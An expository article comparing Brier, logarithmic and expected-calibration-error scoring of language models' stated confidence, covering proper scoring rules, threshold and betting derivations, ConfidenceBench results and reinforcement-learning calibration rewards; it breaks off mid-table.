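# Brier and logarithmic scoring of language models' stated confidence

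## What is scored when a language model states its confidence

A language model can answer a question and also state the probability that its answer is right, such as "Paris, 95%". This probability is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. It is a forecast, so it can be graded with the usual measures for forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The logarithmic score (log score) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with the share of right answers among answers grouped by confidence. Lower is better for all three.

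The Brier and logarithmic scores come from forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for meteorologists, who had argued for half a century about how to verify a weather forecast. His original formula adds up the squared differences between forecast and result over every possible outcome, so on a yes/no event it gives twice the value that people now call the Brier score. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" or "medium" after its own answers to arithmetic questions, and believed they were the first to get a model to express calibrated confidence in words. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, got usable confidence numbers from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and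 Llama 2 by prompting alone. The formats and definitions from both papers are still in use, but the models they measured are several generations old.

### Getting a number out of the model

In the simplest format, the prompt asks the model for its best guess, then a number from 0 to 1 for the probability that the guess is right, and nothing else. Tian and colleagues compared this one-stage format with a two-stage one, in which the model first gives only its guess and a second message asks for the probability. In both formats, the number comes after the answer and depends on it. Current reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before the answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the model produces its reasoning, answer and confidence in that order in a single generation, so the confidence can draw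 on all of the reasoning.

The choice of format can change the results considerably. For ChatGPT on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.234 when the model gave the probability with the answer and 0.340 when it gave it afterwards. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the figures were 0.068 and 0.131. But when the prompt asked for two guesses with a probability for each, the difference on TriviaQA nearly disappeared (0.050 and 0.047), so neither format is better as a general rule. Asking for several guesses also lets the model's probabilities determine which answer is graded, because the experimenters kept the guess the model rated highest.

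Some prompts ask for confidence in words instead of digits, and researchers must then convert the words to numbers. Tian and colleagues tried two methods. One used a survey in which 123 people gave the probability they attach to phrases like "almost certain". The other used how often the model had been right when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions. Lin and colleagues divided the scale into five equal parts, one for each of five words, and assigned each word the midpoint of its part, so "medium" counted as 0.5.

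Stated confidence is easily confused with two other numbers. The first is the probability of the exact answer string, which is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each successive token (a word or a piece of a word). Lin and colleagues point out that this measures uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim. If an answer has ten equally likely phrasings, no single phrasing can have a probability above 10%, even if the model is certain of the claim. The second is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when it is shown its answer and asked whether it is true or false. This number concerns the claim rather than its wording. Both numbers require access to the model's internal probabilities, which many providers did not offer when Tian and colleagues ran their tests, whereas stated confidence requires only the text the model writes.

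The other number is agreement between repeated samples. An experimenter asks the model the same question sixteen times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share that match, so twelve out of sixteen gives 0.75. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) states the assumption needed to read this share as a degree of belief, which is that the proportions of the model's sampled answers exactly match its uncertainty. This is a strong assumption, because much of the variation comes from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, the sixteen answers will agree whether they are right or wrong, even though what the model knows has not changed. Stated confidence does not rest on this assumption, but Matta and colleagues note that it presupposes that the model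 can assess its own answer and express that assessment as a calibrated number.

Evidence is mixed on whether stated confidence or sample agreement is better calibrated. Tian and colleagues could not read token probabilities from the closed models, so they used a form of sample agreement, estimating the probability of an answer from ten samples. On TriviaQA this gave ChatGPT an ECE of 0.140, against 0.068 for one-stage stated confidence. Matta and colleagues found the reverse with a newer reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, where the root-mean-square calibration error was 0.251 for sample agreement and 0.778 for stated confidence. The models, questions and error formulas all differ, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that stated confidence is not inherently well calibrated. In the later experiment, nearly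 all the stated values were at the extremes of the scale. Wang and colleagues found a similar concentration in three other open models on mathematics problems, where fewer than 5% of responses, including those with wrong answers, had a stated confidence below 0.5.

### The event that the confidence is about

A language model's stated confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is correct. That answer is either right or wrong, even when the question has hundreds of possible answers. Here, c is the stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and z is the correctness outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

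Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and states 60%. The answer is wrong, so z = 0, and the score depends only on the 0.6 and the 0. It doesn't matter how much of the remaining 40% the model would have given Canberra. If the model were scored on a full forecast over several outcomes, the probability on Canberra would enter the calculation. Scoring only the confidence in the given answer also allows questions with more than one right answer. Lin and colleagues included tasks such as naming any prime number below 208, where every valid prime gives z = 1.

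A score that looks at one answer per question cannot detect when a model's confidences in different answers are inconsistent with each other. Matta and colleagues took several different answers sampled from a model for the same question and asked for a confidence in each. At most one answer could be right, so the confidences should have summed to at most 1. On average, the sum differed from 1 by about 5.

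A person or program also has to decide whether each answer is correct. Tian and colleagues found that exact string matching rejected too many correct answers, so they had a language model judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference. They used GPT-3.5 for two of their datasets and GPT-4 for TriviaQA, because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human evaluator there. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct answer given with 95% confidence, the Brier loss on that answer rises from 0.0025 to 0.9025.

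Even when a grader makes no mistakes, the event being scored depends on what the grader counts as correct. *FireWorldBench* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 9,074 questions about how fires develop. Some of the questions call for a confidence and a structured report with several required fields, such as the region, the trend and the cause. A report with eight of nine fields right earns 8/9 for accuracy, but its correctness outcome for the Brier score is z = 0, because z is 1 only if every field is right. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question with three right options, a model that picks two of them gets 2/3 for accuracy, but its confidence is scored against z = 0.

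A model that treats "confidence" as the share of the report it expects to get right would state about 0.89 on the eight-out-of-nine report. It would be right about the share, but its Brier loss would be 0.79 because z is 0 unless the whole report is correct. Both readings of "confidence" are reasonable, but only one matches the grading, so a high loss of this kind may reflect a mismatch between prompt and grader as much as a badly judged probability. Partial credit also adds to accuracy in FireWorldBench but never to z, so the rate at which z equals 1 can only be equal to or lower than the figure in the accuracy column. Chen and colleagues describe their score as the consistency of confidence with complete answers and do not claim that it isolates calibration.

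### The three measures

For a single answer the two scoring rules are:

Brier loss = (c − z)²

log loss = −ln c if the answer is right, and −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

The Brier and logarithmic rules each assign a loss to every answer separately. A model's Brier score and log score are the averages of these losses over all questions. The log score uses natural logarithms.

| Stated confidence | Brier loss, right | Brier loss, wrong | Log loss, right | Log loss, wrong |
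|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |

At 50% confidence, the loss is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The two rules diverge in the bottom rows, where most of present models' answers fall. Raising the stated confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 99% adds 0.17 to the Brier loss, which cannot exceed 1. It adds 2.303 to the log loss, which has no upper limit and is infinite for a wrong answer at 100%.

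ECE is a different sort of object, because it has no value for a single answer. The evaluator divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width and sorts the answers into them by stated confidence. Each bin gets two averages, its mean confidence and its accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are right. ECE is the average absolute gap between the two, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

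ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. The formula is the one in Wang and colleagues, who leave the number of bins open. Other papers vary more than the number of bins. Lin and colleagues put equally many answers in each bin and call the result mean absolute deviation. Matta and colleagues use twenty bins, square the gaps, and take the square root of the weighted average. Two calibration errors from different papers are therefore often not on the same scale.

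A hypothetical model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 42 (70%) right. It states 50% on the other 40 and gets 20 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The log score is 0.736. The Brier score is 0.25 both overall and within each group, even though the first group is overconfident by 20 percentage points and the second is perfectly calibrated.

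### Why the true probability costs least

Let p be the probability that the answer is right. A model that states c then has a Brier loss of (1 − c)² with probability p and of c² with probability 1 − p. The expected loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain c, so it is the loss that remains whatever confidence the model states. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The first term is the loss added when c differs from p, and it is zero when they are equal. In the example, the loss was 0.04 + 0.21 for the overconfident group and 0 + 0.25 for the calibrated group.

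The expected log loss splits in the same way:

−p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c) = H(p) + D(p‖c),

with

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

D(p‖c) = p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)).

H(p) is the entropy of p, a standard measure of how uncertain a yes/no event is, and it again does not depend on c. D(p‖c) is the divergence of c from p (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). To see that it is never negative, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Then

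−D(p‖c) = p ln(c/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)) ≤ (c − p) + (p − c) = 0,

and equality holds only when c = p. If p is exactly 0 or 1, one of the two terms drops out and the expected loss is zero at c = p and positive elsewhere.

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other stated probability does as well. The two identities show that both rules are strictly proper. Many natural-looking rules are not, such as the unsquared gap |c − z|, where lower is better. With p = 0.7, its expected value is 0.42 at a stated confidence of 70% and 0.30 at 100%, so stating 100% scores better than stating the true probability. ECE can't be tested this way because it has no per-answer loss, and Lin and colleagues note that their own binned measure is not a proper scoring rule.

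With the same p = 0.7, stating 70% gives the lowest expected loss under both proper rules, 0.21 on the Brier score and 0.611 on the log score. Stating 90% gives 0.25 and 0.765, which exceed those minimums by 0.04 and 0.154. Stating 50%, which is equally far from p, gives the same 0.25 on the Brier score but only 0.693 on the log score. The Brier excess therefore depends only on the distance from p, while the log excess also depends on direction and is larger here for the error toward certainty.

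So far p has been treated as known, but for a real model it is not. Any single answer is either right or wrong, so p is the share of correct answers in some class, and its value depends on the class chosen. Lin and colleagues grouped answers by type of arithmetic problem and used GPT-3's accuracy on each type as the training label. They note that "10 × 10 = 100" could therefore receive a low confidence label, because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate a success rate for each question by sampling fifty responses to it. In their theory, they define p more narrowly still, as the probability that an answer is right given everything in the context that influences the confidence the model states.

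A model that samples its text may also state different confidences in the same context. If the sampled confidence gives no further information about whether the answer is right, the Brier identity still holds with (c − p)² replaced by its average. When p is 0.7, a model that states 60% half the time and 80% the other half has an expected Brier loss 0.01 higher than one that always states 70%. Wang and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the loss of a model whose stated confidences cluster far from p. On answers with an even chance of being right, a model that never states less than 90% has an expected Brier loss of at least 0.41, compared with 0.25 for one that states 50%.

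## The case for the Brier score

The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper, so people who choose the Brier score usually cite other properties. It needs no bins, its penalty for a single answer never exceeds 1, and an error of a given size in the stated probability adds the same expected loss anywhere on the scale.

The Brier score has an advantage over ECE because it doesn't use bins. Suppose a model states 62% confidence on half of its answers and gets 72% of them right, and states 68% on the other half and gets 58% right. With ten equal bins, every answer falls in the bin from 60% to 70%, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two halves fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is 0.233 in both cases because it depends only on each answer's confidence and outcome. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang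 and colleagues, 2026) gives the lack of bins as a reason for making the Brier score its main measure.

*this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a model that picks among options and returns a probability, which other software compares with a threshold. Its developers argue that the Brier score suits this use because the penalty is calculated from the probability itself rather than its logarithm, which limits the penalty for a rare confident error. In a test of 200 questions, for example, one wrong answer given at 100% confidence adds 0.005 to the Brier score. The developers still trained their model on a mixture of the Brier and log losses.

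### Selten's axioms

The equal treatment of errors across the scale is the most disputed of these properties. The economist Reinhard Selten defended it with a set of axioms. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, wanted a way to compare theories that predict the results of experiments as probabilities. He proved that four conditions leave only the quadratic rule (the Brier score in its form for any number of outcomes), apart from the choice of zero point and unit:

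- The score does not depend on how the evaluator numbers the outcomes.
- Adding an outcome with probability zero does not change the score.
- The score is strictly proper.
- If the truth is p and a theory states r, the expected loss from the error is the same as if the truth were r and the theory stated p. Selten called this neutrality.

The log score meets every condition except neutrality, so the argument against it depends on that condition. On a yes/no event, swapping the stated confidence c and the true probability p leaves the excess Brier loss, (c − p)², unchanged but changes the excess log loss. The excess log loss is 0.154 for stating 90% when the truth is 70%, but 0.116 for stating 70% when the truth is 90%. Selten argued for neutrality because a rule without it favors some theories merely because of where their probabilities lie.

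The Brier score adds the same 0.01 penalty for miscalibration whether a model states 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time, or states 90% and is always right. Some evaluators will reasonably object that the first mistake is much worse, because that model gives zero probability to an error that happens one time in ten, while the second model is only too cautious.

*QSL Comparison*, which compares the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic rules, describes a related argument that Friedman made in 1979 and 1983. Friedman held that a rule should also encourage a forecaster to be close to the truth, as measured by some distance, and proved that the quadratic rule does this. For example, if the truth is 70%, a forecast of 86% is closer to it than one of 52%. The Brier score gives the closer forecast a smaller added loss (0.026, against 0.032 for 52%), while the log score gives it a larger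 one (0.085, against 0.067). Nau replied in 1985 that Friedman's requirement only adds a transitivity property among probability distributions, which is hard to justify. Neither argument establishes why distance on the probability scale should matter, and it helps to look at what people do with a stated confidence to answer that.

### Averaging over users' thresholds

Suppose a user relies on a model's answer only when the stated confidence is above a threshold t. Let the loss be t for relying on a wrong answer and 1 − t for passing over a right one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is (1 − p)t for relying on it and p(1 − t) for passing it over. Relying on it has the lower expected loss exactly when p is greater than t, so t is the right threshold for a user with these losses. Someone who relies on answers only above 90% therefore treats relying on a wrong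 answer as nine times as bad as passing over a right one.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If carrying it on a dry day loses 2 units of utility and getting caught without it in the rain loses 3, it is worth carrying when the probability of rain is above 2/5.

Now suppose there are many users, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, and double all the costs, which only changes the unit. If the answer is right, the users with thresholds of c or more pass it over, and the average loss is

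∫ from c to 1 of 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − c)².

If the answer is wrong, the users with thresholds below c rely on it, and the average loss is

∫ from 0 to c of 2t dt = c².

The Brier score is the average loss across a population of users whose confidence thresholds for acting on an answer are evenly spread. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence adds far more loss than a right one because it misleads every user with a threshold below 90%, while the right one is ignored only by the few users with higher thresholds.

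This also explains why errors of equal size add the same expected loss. If the true probability is p and the model states a higher value c, only users with thresholds between p and c decide differently than they would if it stated p. A user with threshold t in that range relies on the answer, which raises their expected loss by 2t(1 − p) − 2(1 − t)p = 2(t − p) compared with passing it over. Integrating over t from p to c gives (c − p)², the same excess as the algebra of expected losses gave. The same reasoning applies when the model understates the probability.

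The result is a special case of a theorem in Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), which proved that a single method of comparing forecasters covers all proper scoring rules and all simple decisions between two options. Levinstein writes the theorem with a weight m(t) on each threshold t. The loss is the integral of (1 − t)m(t) from c to 1 for a right answer, and of t·m(t) from 0 to c for a wrong one. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and any other weight that is positive almost everywhere gives another strictly proper rule. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) has an accessible proof of the general form.

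Different weights suit different decisions. Levinstein thinks weights concentrated near 50% fit forecasts of rain better, because few people's plans depend on whether the chance is above 5% or above 95%. Those weights give the spherical score, a third strictly proper rule.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used the threshold argument to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They first put a threshold t in each prompt and gave the model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. In preliminary experiments, the model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold. They then had the model state a confidence c instead, and averaged a rescaled reward over evenly spread thresholds. The result is z − (c − z)², which is one point for a right answer minus the Brier loss. The reward has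 the extra point because it includes what users gain from right answers, while the Brier loss includes only their mistakes in deciding whether to rely on an answer.

Besides weighting all thresholds equally, the derivation of the Brier score assumes that the penalties for the two mistakes add up to the same total at every threshold. Levinstein's weight m(t) is the product of how likely a threshold is and how much is at stake there, and the Brier score requires this product to be constant. Another natural choice is to set the penalty at 1 for a missed right answer, whatever the user's threshold, and at t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, as in the first reward that Wu and colleagues tried. Averaging these penalties over the same evenly spread thresholds gives 1 − c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) − c for a wrong one. This rule is also strictly proper, but its penalties have no upper limit, and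 a wrong answer at 99% confidence receives a penalty of 3.6.

Wu and colleagues arrive at the Brier score because they first rescale the reward at each threshold to stay between −1 and 1. The upper limit on the Brier loss therefore depends on assuming that users with strict thresholds have no more at stake overall than users with lenient ones, which seems doubtful for a hospital that acts only above 99%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which grades open models' replies at stated thresholds, reports results with and without the rescaling where the choice affects a conclusion.

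Equal weights across thresholds are still a sensible default for an evaluator who knows nothing about the users. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) score the probability of success that a language-model agent reports at each step of a task. They call the Brier score the "bounded symmetric baseline" and also report the log score and a bounded rule with weights proportional to t(1 − t)³, which peak at a threshold of 25%.

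An evaluator who knows the thresholds can do better than the default Brier score. Suppose a system acts only on answers with stated confidence above 80%. Stating 50% when the true probability is 30% changes none of its decisions, but stating 90% when the true probability is 70% does change them. Both errors add 0.04 to the expected Brier loss.

### ConfidenceBench

A general benchmark has no particular user in mind, so the default fits it fairly well. ConfidenceBench, the benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 four-option questions, which the first author wrote without help from a language model and keeps private. There are 50 in each of four categories:

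- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
- High-precision mathematics, where one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable questions, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

The prompt asks for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 25 means a random guess. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times.

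The benchmark counts a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse hard questions look better than they are. The expected loss per refusal is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which is also the benchmark's baseline for calibrated guessing. Most refusals came on word-lookup questions, often because a model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, and its refusals account for about 0.035 of its Brier score of 0.133, although declining to quote a book is weak evidence of how well a model judges its own answers.

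The table gives the three best models, the human tester and the five models that did worse than the baseline. The ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 ± 0.006 | 0.069 ± 0.009 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 ± 0.012 | 0.086 ± 0.019 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 ± 0.006 | 0.067 ± 0.010 |
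| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 ± 0.005 | 0.124 ± 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 ± 0.011 | 0.198 ± 0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 ± 0.005 | 0.188 ± 0.008 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 ± 0.002 | 0.169 ± 0.003 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 ± 0.017 | 0.344 ± 0.023 |

The other seven models scored between 0.121 and 0.183. GPT-5 did better at standard and high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than at low effort (0.141).

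ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. They are comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, and the two tie at 0.103. Opus 4.6 comes first only on the unrounded scores, by less than 0.001, which is far smaller than the variation between runs. The runs also repeat the same 200 questions, so they do not show how much the scores would change with different ones. If the loss on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 200 questions would have a standard error of 0.014. The finding that two models beat the human tester rests on a difference of 0.002, and the tester was one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

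The paper also treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration alone: "lower values indicate better calibration". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the score also reflects resolution (how far accuracy differs between answers given high and low confidence), so a better score cannot be credited to calibration alone. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) split the Brier scores of stated confidence into parts and found problems with both calibration and resolution. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4 but a higher ECE.

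The paper's conclusion about the two leading models may still be right, but the better evidence for it is in the appendix. There, smoothed ECE, which avoids hard bin edges, is 0.059 for Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On ordinary ECE, GPT-5 Standard is the best model, 0.002 better than Opus 4.6, and the human tester scores better than every model.

A well-calibrated model can get a worse Brier score than a guesser. A guesser who is right 25% of the time and always states 25% gets 0.1875. A model that is right 67.3% of the time and always states 67.3% is just as well calibrated, but it gets 0.220. Claude Opus 4.1 has that accuracy and scored 0.191, so scoring worse than the guesser is weak evidence that it is badly calibrated. The evidence is much stronger for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 but would have scored 0.247 by stating its overall accuracy every time.

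On the unknowable questions, the better models often stated 25% confidence even though they were right more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues think such underconfidence is preferable to overconfidence in most deployments. The Brier score does not reflect this preference because it penalizes both equally. An evaluator who shares the preference would need a scoring rule that puts more weight on high thresholds.

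ConfidenceBench's earlier, undated edition, *Confidence Bench*, had 100 questions, each answered with a confidence rating from 1 to 10. A right answer at full confidence earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 100. The human tester scored 397, Claude 3.5 Sonnet −574, GPT-4o −2,038 and Gemini 1.5 Pro −3,714. In the 2026 edition, the best models are level with the human tester, but the questions and scoring have changed, so comparing the two editions does not show how much models have improved.

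The 2026 results do not cover current models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, or any open-weight model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues plan a public leaderboard for new releases.

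## The case for the logarithmic score

Supporters of the log score object to the Brier score's limited penalty and its equal treatment of errors across the scale, which others consider strengths. They consider it a serious mistake for a model to state 99.9% confidence when it is right 99% of the time, and they think a score should reflect that. They also argue for the log score on grounds of likelihood, information and gambling.

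### Likelihood and information

The log loss depends only on the probability given to what happened, a property called locality. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, illustrates it with an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing. Another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The second forecaster gave the result a higher probability and gets the lower log loss (0.60 against 0.69). The Brier score puts the first forecaster slightly ahead (0.19 against 0.20), because the second put all the remaining probability on a draw. Bernardo proved in 1979 that the log score is essentially the only proper local rule when there are more than two possible outcomes (*Minimum scoring rule inference*, 2014).

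Locality gives the log score no advantage for stated confidence. An answer is either right or wrong, so the stated confidence c also fixes the probability of the other outcome, and the Brier score is as local as the log score. Locality favors the log score only when a model gives a probability to each of several options and the evaluator scores all of them. Even then, *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), which supports local rules, acknowledges that locality alone does not show which kind of rule is better.

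The argument from likelihood applies to stated confidence. If the answers are treated as independent, the sum of the log losses is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to its whole record of right and wrong answers, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For example, if a model gives 90% confidence on one answer and 80% on another, and both are right, the log losses are 0.105 and 0.223. Their sum, 0.329, is also the log loss on a single forecast that gives a 72% probability to both answers being right. The Brier score lacks this consistency. The separate losses add up to 0.05, but the loss on the joint forecast, which has four possible outcomes, is 0.059.

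Choosing the forecasts with the lowest total log loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) calls the foundation of classical parametric inference. Comparing likelihoods is most straightforward when two sets of confidences are about the same answers, such as those from two prompts, because two models usually give different answers and their likelihoods then describe different events.

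The log score also measures information. Divided by ln 2, it is roughly the number of bits per answer needed to record which answers were right, using a code built from the stated probabilities. Without useful confidences, recording 1,000 outcomes takes 1,000 bits. If a model states 90% every time and is right 90% of the time, the record takes about 469 bits. If the model states 99% with the same accuracy, the record takes about 677 bits.

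### Betting on the answers

The log score also has a meaning in money, which comes from a betting scheme that Kelly published in 1956. A bettor divides all her wealth between "right" and "wrong" on each answer, in the proportions c and 1 − c, and a bookmaker pays double on whichever side wins. Her wealth is multiplied by 2c if the answer is right and by 2(1 − c) if it is wrong. After N answers, with L as the average log score, her wealth has changed from W₀ to W, where

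ln(W/W₀) = N(ln 2 − L).

At even odds, the bettor's wealth grows if her log score is below ln 2 (0.693), the score for stating 50% every time. At other odds, her growth rate is the bookmaker's log score minus hers. The excess log loss D(p‖c) is therefore the growth she gives up by betting as if the probability were c when it is actually p.

The table shows the results for a bettor who starts with 1 unit and bets on ten answers, nine of which are right. The model states the same confidence in each answer.

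| Stated confidence | Final wealth | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 80% | 27.5 | 0.362 | 0.100 |
| 90% | 39.7 | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 0.470 | 0.098 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | 0.100 |

Stating 90% does best on all three measures. The next best choice depends on the measure. Stating 99% gets a slightly better Brier score than stating 80%, because 99% is closer to 90%, but the bettor ends up with about three times as much money at 80% as at 99%. At 100%, she puts nothing on "wrong" and loses everything on the one wrong answer. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) accounts for this in its treatment of Kelly betting by having the gambler always bet something on every outcome.

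*The problem with the Brier score* cites cases in which the Brier score gives the better score to the wrong one of two forecasts, and concludes that meteorologists should replace it with a score based on likelihood. The paper counts a result as wrong if it is counterintuitive, regardless of what the forecast's users prefer. If the true rate is 90%, many people will share the intuition that 80% is a better forecast than 99%, because 80% overstates the error rate by a factor of two while 99% understates it by a factor of ten. But someone who cares about the difference in percentage points can consistently reject that intuition, since 99% is closer to 90%.

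The betting argument also rests on assumptions. The bettor must stake everything each time, at odds that leave the bookmaker no margin. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) explains that Kelly advised holding some wealth back when there is a margin. The bettor's gains and losses must also compound. *Adversarial Thermodynamics* (2025) contrasts this multiplicative growth with the work from an engine, which is additive. In many uses of language models, losses are additive too. For example, a company that refunds $50 for every wrong reply loses $100 on two, and the first mistake does not change the cost of the second. The argument fits best where one confident mistake can end the whole enterprise.

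### Errors near certainty

An error of size d in the stated confidence always adds d² to the expected Brier loss, but the excess log loss also depends on the true probability p. Its first derivative with respect to c is zero at c = p, and its second derivative there is 1/(p(1 − p)), so for small errors it is about

d²/(2p(1 − p)).

This is 2d² when p is 50%, 5.6d² at 90%, 51d² at 99% and 501d² at 99.9%.

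Suppose the true probability is 99.9% and the model states 99%. The excess Brier loss is 0.009², or 0.00008. The excess log loss is

0.999 ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.001 ln(0.001/0.01) ≈ 0.0067.

The approximation would have given 0.041, six times the exact value, because an error of 0.9 points is not small when p is only 0.1 points from certainty. Errors this close to the end of the scale require the exact formula.

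The two scores use different units, so it helps to compare this error with a more ordinary one. Stating 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier loss and 0.020 to the expected log loss. Stating 99% when the truth is 99.9% adds less than a hundredth as much to the Brier loss, but a third as much to the log loss. The opposite mistake, stating 99.9% when the truth is 99%, adds the same 0.00008 to the Brier loss but 0.014 to the log loss, about twice as much as the underconfident mistake.

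A bigger penalty doesn't make a small test more informative, though. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has an 82% chance of answering all 200 questions correctly in a 200-question test, and a model that is right 99% of the time still has a 13% chance. Under either score, the evidence for telling the two models apart is the number of wrong answers, and there will be very few in a test of this size.

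The thresholds at which people act on an answer offer another way to see the difference. The Brier score gives every threshold t the same weight, while the log score gives it a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)). Putting this weight into the loss for a right answer gives

∫ from c to 1 of (1 − t)/(t(1 − t)) dt = ∫ from c to 1 of (1/t) dt = −ln c,

and the loss for a wrong answer becomes −ln(1 − c) in the same way. The total weight on thresholds between 50% and 90% is 2.20. Between 90% and 99% it is 2.40, and between 99% and 99.9% it is 2.31. Each extra nine therefore counts about as much as the last. Under the Brier score, the weights on the same three ranges are 0.8, 0.18 and 0.018.

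This suits a system that acts only when it is nearly certain. But the log score puts just as much weight on thresholds near zero, where a user would rely on an answer that is almost certainly wrong, and few people use a model that way. A weight of 1/(1 − t) emphasizes only high thresholds. It gives the strictly proper rule from the case for the Brier score, with a loss of 1 − c for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) − c for a wrong one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, train models on a version of this rule and call it the Brier-log hybrid.

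### Rewarding Doubt

The log score is mainly used on stated confidence as a training reward. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, treats confidence as a betting game in which stating high confidence means placing a large bet on the answer. It trains the model with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, and the reward is the log loss with its sign reversed.

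The model first writes its answer, which the training program then holds fixed. In a separate step, the model writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and only this number affects the reward. When Tan and colleagues instead trained answers and confidence together on the log reward alone, accuracy fell to almost zero. Bani-Harouni and colleagues replace confidences of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the reward finite, and rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1.

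The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The table compares the result with other methods on the same dataset. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
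| Five guesses, each with a probability | 0.161 | 0.667 | 60.2% |
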